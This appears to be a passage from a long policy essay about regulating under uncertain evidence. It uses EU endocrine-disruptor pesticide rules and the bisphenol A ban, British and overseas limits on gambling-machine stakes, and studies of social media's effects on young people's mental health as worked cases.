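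The case for keeping cyprodinil is weaker. In its June 2026 letter to the committee, PAN Europe points out that the request for a derogation arrived after the legal deadline. EFSA had also found high risks to wild mammals and aquatic life, which were by themselves grounds for refusing renewal. By then the Commission had proposed banning cyprodinil, but another draft on the same agenda would have extended the approvals of both fungicides again.

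At the end of September 2026 the committee finally banned buprofezin, an insecticide that affects the thyroid. It was the only endocrine disruptor banned at that meeting, according to PAN Europe's *More delay in EU’s protection against hazardous pesticides* (2026). On 7 December, a week before the committee's next meeting, PAN Europe's *A call for a ban of 12 harmful pesticides without further delay* (2026) described decisions on several proposed bans as still stalled.

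So politics accounts for more than two years of delay for fludioxonil and more than one for cyprodinil. The earlier delays were longer, about six years and eight years from the original expiry dates to EFSA's findings. The need to show a mechanism probably added to these earlier delays, but EU pesticide reviews are slow even without it. The EU has extended the approval of the weedkiller mecoprop-P by a total of nine and a half years, and the main concern there is that children near treated fields may absorb too much of it. Another weedkiller, halosulfuron-methyl, has been officially classified as toxic to reproduction since 2017. That classification does not require showing a hormonal mechanism and should normally rule out approval, yet in June 2026 the Commission was proposing to extend the weedkiller's approval too.

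National authorities may be able to act sooner. In a case about a product containing fludioxonil, the EU Court of Justice ruled that they must take the latest science into account when authorising products. PAN Europe's *PAN Netherlands calls for the withdrawal of 50 endocrine disrupting pesticide products* (2026) describes an attempt to use this ruling in the Netherlands.

Other changes would make delay easier. *Regulation 1107/2009* (Williams, 2026) outlines a Commission proposal to extend the maximum period for using up a banned pesticide from 18 months to three years where no reasonable alternative exists. States that use the derogation would no longer have to submit a phase-out plan. National governments endorsed a version of the package in September 2026, over the objections of several medical societies. The Endocrine Society's *Joint Letter on the European Commission’s Food and Feed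 Safety Omnibus Proposals* (2026) warns that the package could prolong exposure to pesticides after evidence of hormonal effects emerges.

### Known, presumed and suspected disruptors

The pesticide criteria allow only two outcomes, so a substance with incomplete but worrying evidence is treated the same as one with no sign of harm. The EU's general rules on classifying and labelling chemicals now include a middle category. This category has applied to new substances since 1 May 2025, with a longer transition for those already on the market.

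Category 1 covers known and presumed endocrine disruptors. "Known" normally means that the evidence comes from humans, and "presumed" that it comes from animals or from other methods that predict harm equally well. Category 2 covers suspected disruptors, for which the evidence is not convincing enough for category 1. Assessors can also use category 2 if they seriously doubt that an effect in animals is relevant to people.

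*Impact of the new hazard classes in the CLP regulation* (Kättström, Beronius and colleagues, 2025) compares these definitions with the pesticide criteria. The classification rules require a "biologically plausible link" between hormonal activity and harm, while the pesticide criteria require the harm to be a consequence of that activity. The difference is small in practice because the pesticide criteria accept plausibility as evidence that the harm is a consequence. Williams also sees a very close match between category 1 and the substances that qualify under the pesticide criteria.

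Category 2 sets a lower standard of proof than Category 1, but assessors still need some evidence of hormonal activity, of harm and of a plausible link between them. A chemical that clearly harms people through an unknown pathway would qualify for neither category, however strong the population studies were. It might still be classified as a carcinogen or as toxic to reproduction, because those classifications depend on the harm and not on how it arises.

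Campaigners want category 2 to have more serious consequences. EDC-Free Europe's *More efficient protection from endocrine disrupting chemicals in REACH* (2025) argues that the EU should be able to restrict suspected disruptors in consumer products, partly because this would encourage companies to design safer products. The proposal is reasonable for avoidable exposures, such as a scent in a toy. For a chemical that is hard to replace, a warning and a duty to test further would usually fit the evidence better than a ban.

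### Bisphenol A and a ban by another route

The EU banned bisphenol A from food packaging without using the pesticide test. Manufacturers had used the chemical for decades in hard plastics and in the linings of food cans, from which small amounts pass into food. The EU banned bisphenol A from babies' bottles in 2011 as a precaution. In 2017 it identified the chemical as an endocrine disruptor under its general chemicals law, but that did not remove it from food packaging. The Food Packaging Forum reported in 2020 that a Commission review had found that the rules on food-contact materials had no guidance for managing endocrine disruptors.

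Those rules start instead from the amount people can safely consume. In April 2023 EFSA cut its estimate of the safe daily intake of bisphenol A from 4,000 to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, a 20,000-fold reduction. Many Europeans were taking in hundreds of times the new limit. In December 2024 the Commission adopted a ban on bisphenol A in food-contact materials, which took effect for most uses in July 2026.

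EFSA based the new limit mainly on effects on the immune system. Mice exposed in the womb had more of a type of white blood cell involved in inflammation. EFSA did not have to show that a hormonal change had caused the increase, but it did have to decide whether the increase was harmful. The European Medicines Agency objected that nobody had shown the increase leads to disease. Germany's risk assessment institute also disagreed with EFSA's method and proposed a limit 1,000 times higher.

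The disagreement shows that questions about mechanisms remain even when the law doesn't require a mechanism. When researchers measure an early biological change instead of an illness, a regulator needs some reason to believe that the change leads to illness. EFSA's precise figure is therefore open to doubt. Far fewer people would exceed the German limit, so the case for the ban depended partly on which agency was right.

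The table compares these routes.

| Route | Must a hormonal mechanism be shown? | How strong the evidence must be | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide criteria | Yes, at least a plausible one | Enough for a known or presumed disruptor | No approval, unless exposure is negligible or a derogation applies |
| Classification, category 1 | Yes, at least a plausible one | Enough for a known or presumed disruptor | A warning label; other laws may add restrictions |
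| Classification, category 2 | Yes, at least a plausible one | Enough for suspicion | A milder warning label |
| Food-contact rules, as applied to bisphenol A | No | Enough to conclude that people consume more than is safe | A ban |

### When the requirement is worth its cost

The requirement to show an adverse effect already prevents bans on harmless substances, and regulators don't need to know what caused the effect to apply it. This addresses the best argument for requiring a mechanism, which is that hormonal activity is common and often harmless. Soya beans contain a compound that activates oestrogen receptors, and many other substances activate them with no visible effect on a living animal. A law that banned every substance with a positive cell test would therefore remove useful products for little benefit.

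Requiring a causal link excludes more unrelated toxicity, such as late puberty in underfed rats. This makes the "hormone-disrupting" label more accurate, but it does not make a pesticide that harms reproduction by another route any safer. Excluding such pesticides is acceptable only because other EU rules cover the harm they cause.

The link matters most if endocrine disruptors need different treatment from other poisons. Regulators usually look for a dose that has no effect in animals, divide it by a safety factor, often 100, and allow exposure below the result. Many endocrinologists doubt that this method works for chemicals that disrupt hormones. The body's own hormones are already active, so even a small dose of such a chemical may add to their effect, and a brief disturbance in the womb can do permanent damage. EFSA disagreed in 2013, advising that regulators could assess the risks of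 endocrine disruptors in much the same way as the risks of other chemicals. If the endocrinologists are right, a regulator who knows the mechanism can tell when the usual method is unsafe, which is a good reason to ask for evidence of the mechanism before imposing a near-automatic ban.

Waiting for evidence of a mechanism is a poor reason to keep a product on sale. Companies had up to 30 months to supply missing hormonal data, and existing approvals continued in the meantime, so the public bore the risk of the delay. A legislature that wants this evidence could let approval lapse if a company misses the deadline, or limit avoidable uses until the company supplies the data.

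Neither remedy helps with pathways that nobody knows how to test. The legal definition covers the whole hormone system, including insulin and the stress hormone cortisol, but the standard tests were designed mainly around oestrogens, androgens, thyroid hormones and steroid production. A chemical that disrupts another part of the hormone system can pass all of them. For such a chemical, a regulator needs a legal route like the one for bisphenol A, which allows it to act on evidence of harm and exposure before the hormonal mechanism is explained.

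## Acting on the design of a product, and the case of gambling machines

The EU banned bisphenol A from food packaging without settling how the chemical does harm. A regulator can also leave a product on the market and change the features that look most dangerous. Governments have done this with gambling machines for decades, while researchers argued about whether the machines cause addiction. People who often play the machines are much more likely than other gamblers to be problem gamblers, meaning that their answers to a standard questionnaire suggest gambling is seriously harming them. The machines may create the problem, people already prone to it may prefer machines, or both. A survey taken at one time cannot distinguish between these explanations, and a long randomised trial would be unethical.

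A limit on bets can be worthwhile whether the machine made someone a compulsive gambler or they were one already. A gambler losing £200 an hour will lose more slowly if the machine accepts only small bets. The benefit disappears if they play for much longer or gamble elsewhere, but a regulator can measure both.

### What an hour of play costs

A gambling machine keeps, on average, a fixed percentage of every bet, called the house edge. The average cost of playing is therefore:

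expected loss per hour = stake × games per hour × house edge

Until April 2019, roulette machines in British betting shops accepted bets of up to £100 every 20 seconds. Roulette with a single zero has a house edge of 1/37, or about 2.7%, so a customer who bet the maximum at full speed would lose £486 an hour on average. Few people played that fast. The average gap between roulette plays was about 37 seconds, according to suppliers' data in *Evaluation of Gaming Machine*, a government review of an earlier rule.

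Losses also vary widely around the average. About one in six people who bet £100 on red on every spin for an hour at full speed would lose more than £1,800. With a £2 maximum stake, a player with the same bad luck would lose about £37.

The table shows the results of applying the formula to the British limits, assuming a house edge of 10% for slots in betting shops and 5% for slots online. The actual edge varies from game to game.

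| Game | Maximum stake | Shortest time per game | Expected loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting-shop roulette before April 2019 | £100 | 20 seconds | £486 |
| Betting-shop roulette since April 2019 | £2 | 20 seconds | £10 |
| Betting-shop slots | £2 | 2.5 seconds | £288 |
| Online slots, players aged 25 and over | £5 | 2.5 seconds | £360 |
| Online slots, players aged 18 to 24 | £2 | 2.5 seconds | £144 |

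A £2 limit on a slow game with a small house edge is far stricter than the same limit on a fast slot machine.

### What experiments show about each feature

In the best experiment on stakes, Louise Sharpe and colleagues (2005) installed eight machines in Sydney's clubs and hotels, covering every combination of three changes: a maximum bet of A$1 instead of A$10, slower reels, and a ban on large banknotes. They observed 779 players. People on the A$1 machines played for less time, lost less money, and drank and smoked less. The other two changes had no clear benefit. The gambling industry paid for the research, which makes a finding in favour of a limit more credible. But players could move to an ordinary machine nearby, and the researchers did not follow them for months to see whether their gambling problems eased.

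Adrian Parke and colleagues (2016) studied why high stakes might be harmful. They had 32 volunteers play simulated roulette for £20 a bet, £2 a bet or nothing. After playing for £20, the volunteers gathered less information before making decisions in a separate test, but their ability to stop themselves from responding did not change. This modestly supports the idea that high stakes weaken self-control.

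Robert Ladouceur and Serge Sévigny (2006) assigned 43 people to a video gambling machine that ran a game every 5 or every 15 seconds. The faster group played more games and underestimated how many they had played by a wider margin, but did not report less control over their time or money. The formula above gives a stronger reason to limit speed, because playing twice as many games at the same stake costs twice as much.

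A near miss is a losing result that looks close to a win, such as two matching symbols with the third just above the line. Luke Clark and colleagues (2009) found that near misses felt more unpleasant than ordinary losses, yet made people more eager to continue if they had chosen the symbol themselves. Jeffrey Kassinove and Mitchell Schare (2001) gave students near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of plays and then stopped all wins. The 30% group kept playing longest after the wins stopped. But Jeffrey Pisklak and colleagues (2020) found no such effect on persistence in people or pigeons, so the case for regulating near misses as a cause of excessive gambling is weak.

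Regulators have had a better reason than addiction to act against some gambling machine designs. In 1989 Nevada prohibited a program that chose a losing result and then displayed a near miss in its place. Regulators could object that the display misled players about how close they had come to winning, without showing that it made anyone addicted.

The same reasoning applies to losses presented as wins. Someone who bets £1 across 20 lines of a slot machine may win 30p on one of them, and the machine then plays the lights and sounds of a win although the player is 70p worse off. Mike Dixon and colleagues (2010) measured skin conductance, a sign of arousal, in 40 novices and found that they reacted to these losses much as they did to real wins. In a later experiment, Dixon's group replaced the cheerful sound with a negative one, and players estimated more accurately how often they had won. Britain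 banned such celebrations in online slots in 2021, along with spins faster than 2.5 seconds.

Companies' records of play cover far more people than any experiment, but show less about causes. In 2021 online operators gave the British government data on customers' stakes and the risk scores the operators had assigned them. *Government response to consultation on proposals for the introduction of a maximum* (2024), from DCMS, the department responsible for gambling policy, reports that high-risk customers were over-represented among those who bet large amounts. The data could not show why, and even high-risk customers played mainly at low stakes.

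### A £100 bet every 20 seconds

British bookmakers began installing the roulette machines, officially called B2 machines or fixed-odds betting terminals, in the early 2000s. By March 2017 there were 33,611, nearly all in betting shops. They took about £1.8 billion a year from customers. About 30% of that came from the terminals' slot games, which already had a £2 limit.

The bookmakers demanded causal proof before any new restriction. In a submission, their trade body, the Association of British Bookmakers, conceded that three national surveys had not been designed to identify a causal link between machines and problem gambling, but argued that the surveys gave no evidence of a correlation either. When ministers left the limits unchanged after a review, the association welcomed the decision in *Government acted on public's views on gaming machines* because, it said, nobody had proved that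 any gaming machine causes problem gambling.

The claim about correlation was doubtful. Debi LaPlante and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the 2007 survey and found that most kinds of gambling, with the exception of betting-shop machines, had little connection with gambling problems after accounting for how many kinds each person played. The surveys were also too small for precise conclusions about one product. Of the 7,756 adults interviewed for the 2010 survey, fewer than 1% were problem gamblers, so any comparison rested on several dozen people.

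The bookmakers were right that nobody had established causation, but the law did not require proof of it. The Gambling Act 2005 lets ministers set maximum stakes by regulation if Parliament approves. Ministers first tried to deal with high stakes in 2015, by requiring customers to open an account or speak to staff before betting more than £50. Many bet just under £50 instead. Some sessions became longer, and the officials who evaluated the rule could not tell whether these players were thinking more carefully or only playing more.

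The government began a wider review in 2016. DCMS's *Consultation on proposals for changes to Gaming Machines and Social Responsibility Measures* (2017) proposed a maximum stake between £2 and £50, "to reduce the potential for large session losses". This goal was much easier to support with evidence than reducing addiction would have been, because the machines recorded every bet. The Gambling Commission's *Government's consultation on proposals for changes to Gaming Machines and Social Responsibility* describes an analysis of 22 billion "sessions" of play over two years. That must mean individual plays, since otherwise each machine would have had hundreds of sessions a day. Most players were anonymous, though, so the records could show how much someone lost in a session but seldom how much they lost over a year.

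In March 2018 the Gambling Commission, the industry's regulator and the government's statutory adviser, recommended a maximum stake of £2 for slot games on the terminals. For roulette, its *Advice related to gaming machines and social responsibility measures* (2018) recommended a limit "at or below £30". The regulator also saw a strong case for making players identify themselves, so that operators could track each player's losses. Its chief executive said that a lower stake alone would not go far enough.

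Woods Whur's *Gambling Commission publishes its views on FOBTs*, a law firm's summary, explains why the Commission did not choose a £2 limit. It feared that players might adopt riskier strategies, play for longer or move online, and it wanted to keep roulette available to people who enjoyed it. Campaigners accused it of giving in to the industry. The head of BACTA, which represents rival amusement arcades, objected that someone betting £30 could lose £90 in a minute. That is true if all three bets lose, but the average loss would be about £2.40. BACTA presented an unlucky minute as a typical one, although such swings do matter to people who cannot afford them.

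Two months later the government chose £2 for all games on the terminals. The Conservative MP John Whittingdale asked the minister what empirical research had led her to go so far below £30, according to his website. She replied that the Commission's range included £2 and that ministers had taken the lowest figure because "that is what we think will most reduce harm". She cited no study, and there probably wasn't one that could have justified £2 specifically, because how much loss is acceptable is a value judgment. Her argument against £10 was better. She said vulnerable players could still lose enough to cause their families significant harm, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported.

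The Commission's expert advisers more openly defended acting on incomplete evidence. *Recommended prevention activities*, from the Responsible Gambling Strategy Board's advice on a national strategy for 2019 to 2022, argues that limited evidence is no reason for inaction and that the regulator should not have to "prove beyond doubt" that a practice is harmful. The Board wanted the precautionary principle to apply where there was good reason to believe that significant harm might occur. The American court that upheld limits on leaded petrol reasoned similarly, though it was interpreting a statute rather than recommending a policy. The Gambling Commission's *Advice to Government* (2023) also supports precaution where evidence is inconclusive.

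### What the £2 limit changed

The forecasts that ministers used depended heavily on guesses about behaviour. The government expected machine revenue to fall by £980 million a year and the industry's total revenue by £540 million, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Gaming machines and social responsibility measures* (2018), an independent review of the official impact assessment. Officials expected people to spend the difference, about 45% of the lost machine revenue, on other gambling. They also assumed that sessions at lower stakes would last 28% longer. Someone who went from £20 a spin to £2 would then lose about 13% as much as before, so longer play would cancel little of the benefit.

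The government put no monetary value on the reduction in harm. It cited a consultancy's estimate of £430 million to £1.3 billion a year but could not check the calculations. The Regulatory Policy Committee wanted stronger evidence of how problem gamblers would respond, though it accepted that this is very hard to predict. Much of the relevant evidence could be gathered only by introducing the limit and observing its effects.

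The sports minister, Tracey Crouch, resigned in November 2018 over a plan to delay the £2 limit until October 2019. The government then brought the date forward, and the limit took effect on 1 April 2019.

Bookmakers had predicted that more than 4,000 shops would close, with the loss of 21,000 jobs. The Gambling Commission's industry statistics show a fall from about 8,300 shops in March 2019 to about 7,700 a year later. Zarb-Cousin concluded in *Bookies warnings to government exposed as false* that the effect was nowhere near what the industry had claimed. He had campaigned for the limit and was writing for a company that sells gambling-blocking software, but the first year's figures support him. By 2024 there were fewer than 6,000 shops, but the pandemic had kept them shut for months and more customers were betting online, so the later closures are weak evidence of the limit's effect.

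The evidence on displacement is less encouraging. Play on the terminals moved largely from roulette to slot games, which have the same maximum stake but can take a bet every 2.5 seconds. As the table shows, someone playing slots at full speed can expect to lose far more per hour than on £2 roulette, though less than on £100 roulette. Online slots also grew after the limit, but they were already growing before it, and national totals do not show how many players switched because of it.

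The limit ended the largest losses on a single spin. Its effect on problem gambling is much harder to establish. Every betting shop closed in the first lockdown, less than a year after the limit began, and surveys with so few problem gamblers would have missed a modest improvement even without the closures.

### Online slots and younger players

Online slots still had no legal maximum stake. When the government consulted on setting one, 44% of those who answered the question chose £2 and only 7% chose £5, but the government settled on £5 for people aged 25 and over and £2 for those aged 18 to 24. The £5 limit took effect for all adults on 9 April 2025 and the £2 limit on 21 May, according to the law firm Wiggin. Games must also last at least 2.5 seconds, according to another law firm, Harris Hagan.

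The government had much better data on online play than on betting shops, because online customers have accounts. Leading operators supplied records of more than 70 billion spins from the year to March 2023. Only 0.06% of these, or about 42 million, were for more than £5. About 20% of customers had bet more than £5 at least once in a year, but only 0.7% of those aged 25 and over did so on most of their spins. A £5 limit would therefore interfere little with ordinary play, but it would also leave most play by high-risk customers unaffected.

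Ministers based the lower limit on the vulnerability of young adults. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Draft Gambling Act 2005 (Operating Licence Conditions) (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2025), the minister said that people aged 18 to 24 had the highest rate of problem gambling of any age group and less disposable income on average. DCMS added that young adults may be more willing to take risks. The data on stakes gave less support, since young adults bet in much the same way as older ones. They placed slightly more of their bets between £2 and £10 and fewer above £10, and 2.1% of them bet more than £2 on most spins, compared with 3.9% of older players.

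The government had evidence that young adults are at greater risk, but none that a £2 limit would help them more than a £5 limit. The income argument is the most persuasive, because the same loss does more damage to someone with less money. The age boundary also provides a good way to test the policy. Players just under and just over 25 are otherwise very similar, so the Gambling Commission could use operators' account data to compare their losses, time online and signs of distress. If people start losing much more at 25, the lower limit has been working, and there would be a case for extending it.

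### Norway's ban and Australia's one-dollar proposal

In July 2006 Norway stopped slot machines from accepting banknotes. Marianne Hansen and Ingeborg Rossow (2010) compared surveys of teenagers from before and after the change and found that slot machine gambling and problem gambling had each fallen by about a fifth. In July 2007 Norway removed the machines altogether. The state gambling company later introduced replacements that require a personal card and enforce limits on losses.

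Ingeborg Lund (2009) surveyed adults who had played the old machines. After the ban they gambled less often and had fewer gambling problems, and she found no sign that they had moved to other games on a large scale. Calls to the national gambling helpline also fell. Rossow and Hansen (2016) reviewed this and other research and concluded that the restrictions had reduced both gambling and the harm from it.

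These are before-and-after comparisons of one country, so anything else that changed at the time could have affected the results. The two restrictions came only a year apart, so the later surveys may partly reflect the earlier restriction. People may also under-report gambling once it has become less acceptable, and heavy gamblers are less likely to answer surveys. A comparison with similar regions that kept their machines would have been stronger, but the ban covered the whole country. A real effect is still likely because several measures fell at once. It may not have lasted, since University of Bergen surveys put problem gamblers at 0.9% of the population in 2015 and 1.4% in 2019, when online casinos were easy to reach.

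Australia considered a limit like Britain's much earlier. In its 2010 report *Gambling*, the Productivity Commission, which advises the federal government on economic policy, estimated that 600,000 Australians played machines at least weekly and that about 15% of them were problem gamblers. It attributed about 40% of spending on the machines to problem gamblers. Someone playing intensively could easily lose A$1,500 in an hour. A maximum bet of A$1 would cut the expected loss to about A$120 an hour, which is what the formula gives for a game every three seconds and a 10% house edge.

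The Productivity Commission argued that most recreational players already bet less than a dollar at a time, so the A$1 limit would mainly affect people who were losing heavily. It proposed giving the industry until 2016 to adapt its machines. Sharpe's experiment in Sydney supported the proposal, so the evidence for Australia's A$1 limit is stronger than the evidence for Britain's £2 limit. But Australia did not adopt the limit nationally. The federal government instead pursued a reform that would have required players to set a maximum loss in advance, and abandoned it in 2012 after a campaign by the clubs that depended on machine revenue. Most states still allow bets of A$5 or A$10.

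### Evidence for a limit and evidence for a ban

To justify limiting a feature, a regulator has to compare the product with a modified version. Sharpe and colleagues did this when they put A$1 and A$10 machines in the same venues. Their results don't show whether A$1 machines are harmless, or whether people would be better off with no machines.

Before banning a product, regulators need to compare it with whatever people would do without it. If gambling machines cause addiction, removing them prevents new cases. If they mainly attract people who are already prone to it, a ban helps only when the alternatives are less harmful or harder to reach. Regulators can leave this question open when they set a stake limit, but it matters for a ban. Norway's experience is relevant because it includes what former players did next. A ban also takes the product from everyone who enjoys it without harm,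 whereas Britain's £5 limit affects a tiny share of spins.

The case for limiting features fails when players or companies can get around the limits. A lower stake achieves little if people move to a faster game, so a limit on expected loss per hour would be better than a limit on stakes alone. Companies can also design products that fall just outside a legal definition. DCMS first proposed a broad definition of online slots to catch games such as "slingo", a mixture of slots and bingo. It returned to the existing, narrower wording after operators complained of confusion, but promised to revise it if it proved too narrow.

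Regulating a product's design can also fail because the chosen feature is easy to regulate but only loosely connected to the harm. The Gambling Commission's *Call for evidence player protections on Category B gaming machines* reports that the risks of the main casino machines, which had a £5 maximum stake, were at least comparable with those of machines in betting shops. Players lost over £200 in more than 7% of visits. The 2018 reforms left the £5 maximum unchanged. High stakes may be a sign of a gambling problem as well as make it worse, and a limit removes that sign along with the large bets. Operators that use high stakes to identify customers in trouble will then need other signals, such as session length or repeated deposits.

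Some features cannot be limited without destroying the product. A slot machine pays out unpredictably, and psychologists have long suspected that this makes it so hard to stop playing. A machine that paid back 95p for every £1 at regular intervals would have no customers. If unpredictable rewards turn out to be the main cause of harm, a rule against them would amount to a ban on the machines, and a regulator would need enough evidence to justify one. Social media feeds, which critics call addictive by design, raise the same difficulty. Autoplay is easy to switch off, but the unpredictable supply of new posts is much of what people come for.

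## Weighing studies that disagree, and the case of social media and young people

Losses on a gambling machine are easy to count, but the harm people suspect from social media feeds is mainly to mental health, and researchers who know the same literature disagree about its size. The psychologist Amy Orben concluded in *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her thesis, that the effects of digital technology on teenagers were "probably too small to warrant policy change". Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, argue that the harm is large enough to change the mental health of whole populations.

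A regulator has to judge the weight of evidence, which means considering all the relevant studies together and giving more weight to those that are better and more relevant. Counting the studies on each side doesn't work, because studies of the same type tend to share the same flaws.

### Surveys and cohorts

Orben's chapter covers work she published with Andrew Przybylski in 2019, which used three surveys covering 355,358 adolescents in total. Researchers who analyse such surveys must choose which questions measure well-being and which other factors to adjust for, so they can get very different results from the same data. Orben and Przybylski ran thousands of versions of the analysis and examined the full range of results. Teenagers who used more technology had slightly lower well-being, but technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being.

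This method guards against selective reporting, but it cannot show what causes what. Unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones, or trouble at home may lead to both the unhappiness and the phone use. The 0.4% figure also covers television and games. Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and others later reanalysed the surveys and found a much stronger link for girls' use of social media. As with lead and IQ, the share of variation explained is a poor guide to the size of the harm.

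A survey in the English city of Bradford shows how a tiny association translates into people. Pickavance, O'Nions and colleagues (2026), in *Adolescent social media use and its association with mental health*, found that pupils aged 12 to 15 typically reported almost three and a half hours of social media a day. Each extra hour went with a score 1.2% higher on a scale of anxiety and depression. The researchers then estimated what would happen to the share of pupils with serious symptoms if nobody exceeded three hours:

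10.70% − 9.45% = 1.25 percentage points

That is about 13 pupils in a school of 1,000, or 12,500 in a million teenagers. The estimate assumes that social media causes the whole association, that pupils reported their hours accurately and would obey the limit, and that they would do nothing equally harmful with the time they save. If only half the association is causal, the gain falls to about six pupils per school. The researchers say they lack strong evidence that the association is causal.

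Pooling many such surveys does not solve the problem. *Associations Between Social Media Use and Mental Disorders* combined 24 observational studies and found an average correlation of about 0.2, which accounts for more than ten times as much variation as Orben's result. But chance explained almost none of the spread in the studies' results, so the average is hard to apply to any particular group. Any confounding the studies share also remains in the average.

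Cohort studies are better because they establish whether the social media use or the symptoms came first. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,195 young people in Melbourne from childhood. High depressive symptoms were more common a year later among those who used social media for more than two hours a day than among those who used it for less than an hour, a difference of 6.3 in every 100. For girls aged 12 and 13 the difference was 10.8 in every 100, though the margin of error ran from 2.7 to 18.9.

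The researchers adjusted for earlier depression, bullying, sleep and parental support, among other things. But their main analysis adjusted for symptoms from the year before the social media use, so if a girl became depressed in between and then began scrolling more, social media would still look harmful. *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents* also found a link in London between heavy use at 11 or 12 and worse symptoms about two years later. The cohorts make harm to younger teenagers more plausible, but they don't show how large it is.

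### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened to one group of colleges after another between 2004 and 2006, which created a natural experiment. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, compared colleges that had just gained access with colleges that were still waiting:

effect = change at colleges that gained Facebook − change at colleges that did not

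Permanent differences between colleges cancel out, as do national events that affect all students equally. Using about 360,000 survey responses, the researchers found that Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. They estimate that this raised the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%.

The comparison would mislead if mental health had already been worsening faster at the colleges that got Facebook first. Braghieri and colleagues found no sign of this in the earlier surveys, and allowing each group of colleges its own trend reduced the estimate only to 0.077. This is stronger evidence of causation than any survey or cohort study provides. It is less relevant to today's teenagers, because the users were college students and the product has changed. As *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out, the early site had no content feed or general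 photo sharing.

### Paying people to leave

Random assignment deals with confounding directly. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to leave the platform for four weeks, and the users' well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. Before the 2020 US election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, reported in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults, and paid about a quarter of them to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest for one week.

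People who left for longer reported feeling slightly better. The improvement for Instagram was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the many other outcomes they tested. Those who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, so the experiment mostly compared Instagram with those apps, not with life offline. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study, and all participants knew which group they were in.

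Smaller trials have found larger benefits. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) pooled ten randomised trials with 1,491 participants and found an average improvement of 0.25 standard deviations. Some of the gap may be real, since cutting down on all platforms should do more than leaving one. But small trials attract people who already want to cut down, and small trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published. May and colleagues adjusted for unpublished trials, which is difficult with only ten published ones. The election study deserves more weight on the effect of leaving a single platform because its margin of error is far narrower.

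The table converts these results into numbers of people. It assumes that 10% of a group score above a cut-off for serious symptoms, that scores follow a normal distribution, and that everyone improves by the same amount. It also assumes that the effect of Facebook's arrival can be reversed.

| Comparison | Effect in standard deviations | Fewer people above the cut-off, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Colleges without Facebook instead of with it, 2004–2006 | 0.085 | 14 |
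| Adults who left Facebook before the 2020 election | 0.060 | 10 |
| Adults who left Instagram before the 2020 election | 0.041 | 7 |
| Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram | 0.111 | 18 |
| Average of ten small trials | 0.25 | 37 |

The experiments provide the least evidence about teenagers, the age group regulators most want to protect. Britain's technology department (DSIT) tried time limits, night curfews and app removal with 309 families of teenagers. However, DSIT's *Social media intervention research 2026* (2026) is an interview study of their experiences, and its design could not establish causal effects.

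### What individual experiments can miss

Suppose teenagers are lonely because their friends scroll instead of meeting up. One teenager who leaves Instagram will not bring those meetings back, and may feel more left out than before. If everyone left together, they might all be happier:

effect of a ban = effect of giving it up yourself + effect of everyone else giving it up

An experiment on scattered individuals measures only the first part. It can therefore understate the benefit of a ban, or even find harm where a ban would help. It can also overstate the benefit, because someone who quits alone can still hear from friends what is happening online.

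Some students do seem to feel trapped on social media because their peers use it. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues reported in 2023 that, on average, American students wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks if their peers stayed, but would pay $28 to have everyone leave, themselves included. The study measured students' preferences and did not test how leaving would affect their health.

The college study bears on health more directly, because Facebook reached nearly a whole student body at once. If effects through the group were large, the study should have found a much bigger effect than experiments on individuals did. But Facebook's arrival increased severe depression by 0.07 standard deviations, while the 2018 experiment changed how often people felt depressed by 0.09. Braghieri and colleagues think most of the effect may have come from people's own use, though they warn that the studies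 covered different people and periods. Today's platforms may also affect friendships more than the early Facebook did.

Group effects may take time to appear. Allcott, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of School Phone Bans*, studied American schools that made pupils lock their phones in pouches. Well-being fell in the first year but improved in later years, so a study that stopped after a few months would have found only the early harm. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the researchers, told Stanford that students may be talking and playing together more. However, the pouches block more than social media, and only during school hours.

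In July 2026, researchers in Bradford registered a trial that should address part of the problem. According to ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), they will randomise whole year groups, aiming to include 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15. For six weeks, an app will limit half the groups to an hour of social media a day and block it overnight. A Danish protocol, *Effects of reducing screen media use on mental health*, similarly argues for randomising groups of friends.

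Such trials need many groups, because pupils in the same year resemble one another. If 2% of the variation in anxiety lies between year groups, 4,500 pupils in 36 groups provide only as much information as

4,500 / (1 + 124 × 0.02) ≈ 1,300

pupils randomised one by one. A trial of that size has a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of about 0.16 standard deviations. Adjusting for pupils' initial scores will improve on this, but the trial would probably still miss an effect as small as the one in the election study. If it finds nothing when it ends in May 2027, regulators should not conclude that social media is harmless.

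### A small average and a badly affected minority

People who left Facebook improved by an average of 0.06 standard deviations, but a minority could have improved much more. If only 5% benefited and the rest were unaffected, that 5% improved by an average of 1.2 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile.

The clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi thinks that a small number of people use social media so compulsively that it seriously impairs their lives, but that "addiction" is the wrong word for most users. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes her to argue against blanket bans, which would also affect the many young people who benefit. That is a good reason to prefer targeted measures if they work, but the harm still matters even if it affects a small share of users,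 since 1% of ten million teenagers would be 100,000 people.

Several studies suggest that effects vary. Braghieri and colleagues found the largest effects among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics made mental illness more likely. In *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use*, depressive symptoms increased among the young adolescents who reacted strongly to comparing themselves with people who seemed better off, but time on social media did not predict the increase.

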